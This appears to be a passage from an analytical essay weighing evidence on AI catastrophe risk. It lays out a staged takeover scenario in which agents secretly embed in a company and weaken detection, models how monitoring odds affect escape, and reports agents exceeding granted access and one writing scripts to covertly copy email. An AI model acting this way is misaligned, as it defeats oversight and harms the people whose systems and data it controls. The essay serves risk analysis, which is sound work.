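Cheating in a test is a long way from taking over the world. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR used information and access from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess whether the companies' own agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it very hard to shut down. METR expected this to change substantially within months. The companies took part voluntarily, and each could have withdrawn without public notice, so the process would not necessarily have exposed a company with something to hide.

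Cotra describes how a rogue deployment could grow into a takeover. The agents would first establish themselves secretly in an AI company and weaken the systems meant to detect them. They would then recruit newer and more capable models and gain control of the company as it handed more work to AI. Finally, they would seize power by exploiting the dependence of governments and armed forces on the company's systems. Cotra wrote in August 2026 that the attack on Hugging Face felt more than halfway from the cheating of six months earlier to a full takeover. She also predicted that leading agents would probably be able to establish a rogue deployment by early 2027.

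A plan with several stages gives defenders several chances to stop it. Suppose a plan has five independent stages, each with the 69% chance of eventual success that comes from p = 10% and d = 5%. The whole plan then succeeds only 16% of the time. If d is 50%, it succeeds about one time in 5,000. The same multiplication makes long jobs difficult for agents, and it gives sceptics a strong reason to doubt that today's error-prone systems could take over anything.

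The stages may not be independent, though. In Cotra's scenario, the agents weaken the monitoring early on, so d would fall before the later stages. If the first stage has an 18% chance of success and success reduces d to almost nothing, each later stage becomes nearly certain as long as the agents can keep trying, and the whole plan has close to an 18% chance of success. The disagreement then depends on whether people would keep some form of monitoring that the agents could not reach. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, the policy researcher Ritika Verma (2026) argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do.

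A low score on easy questions is therefore only slightly reassuring. It suggests that p is low for long, unfamiliar plans, but it does not measure d, which depends on the companies. Evidence about loss of control should include how quickly people notice a staged escape, as well as the model's benchmark scores.

### Accidents

Failures on easy tasks raise the risk of accidents. A system that cannot read a dial is less useful to an attacker but more dangerous if someone puts it in charge of a factory. Sceptics who emphasise such failures therefore have reason to worry less about misuse and more about accidents.

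A few impressive results can lead people to trust a system with tasks it does badly, as some of the consultants using GPT-4 did. Most such mistakes would do limited damage. An accident would probably have to affect many places at once to cause a global catastrophe. Suppose that 1,000 hospitals use software that makes a serious error on 1% of days. If the errors are independent, about ten hospitals are affected on any given day, and the chance that more than half fail together is practically zero. If all the hospitals use the same model and it fails on the same unusual input, all 1,000 could fail on the same 1% of days, even though the average number of errors is unchanged.

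A test of average accuracy would not distinguish these two arrangements. The relevant evidence for this risk is how a system behaves in its worst cases, whether other systems share its weaknesses, and how quickly people could switch to something else. The reliability measures of Rabanser and colleagues, especially their separate measure of safety, come closer to providing this evidence than a benchmark score does.

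Attempts to make models safer can also create new faults. On 18 November 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, according to Hindustan Times. The agent never ran them. OpenAI suspects the behaviour came from training meant to help models resist malicious instructions, but isn't sure.

Organisations with a lot to lose may test a system for years before they trust it with anything vital, which would keep the risk of global catastrophe low. But hospitals adopted Epic's sepsis tool after it had passed the wrong kind of test. An incident like that harms patients but doesn't threaten humanity, and no AI accident so far has come close to a global catastrophe. The danger would grow if power grids, banks and armed forces came to depend on a few similar models and had no other way to operate.

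### Capability, power and defence

Some sceptics accept that AI systems will become very capable but deny that this makes a catastrophe likely. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the risk depends on a system's power, meaning its ability to change the world, and that people can limit that power. A very capable model with no access to money, machines or networks can do little damage. They also expect people to make a system prove itself in minor matters before letting it make important decisions.

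This is a good reason not to calculate the risk of catastrophe from benchmark scores, but it is less convincing as a prediction of how people will behave. Many companies already give agents access to code, email and the internet, because agents are not much use without it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face obtained access that nobody had decided to give them. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said in November that OpenAI had lost control of "a big chunk of their own compute infrastructure". The point about power therefore holds only as far as the limits on access work.

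Defences also improve, often with the help of the same models, so forecasts will exaggerate the danger if they include improvements in attackers' AI but not in defences. AISI staff spent two weeks using leading models to search for weaknesses in a test version of their own research platform. They found and fixed several, including one that would have allowed an intruder to impersonate other users. In biology, Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the UK has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic.

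The opposite mistake is to assume that a defence protects everyone as soon as it exists. A software company can release a fix within days, but a small hospital may take months to install it, and attackers can look for places that haven't installed it yet. Defences against a new disease take longer still, since people have to develop, manufacture and distribute them. The balance between attack and defence can therefore be quite different in computing and in biology, even if AI helps both sides equally.

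RAND argues that no single safeguard is enough to prevent people from developing weapons with AI. It recommends several layers: restricting access to dangerous tools, screening orders for the materials, detecting misuse, and deterring or responding to attackers. If four independent layers each stop 70% of attempts, only 0.8% get through. An attacker who could try 100 times without consequences would still have a 56% chance of at least one success. If the authorities had a 50% chance of catching the attacker after each failure, the chance of success would fall to 1.6%.
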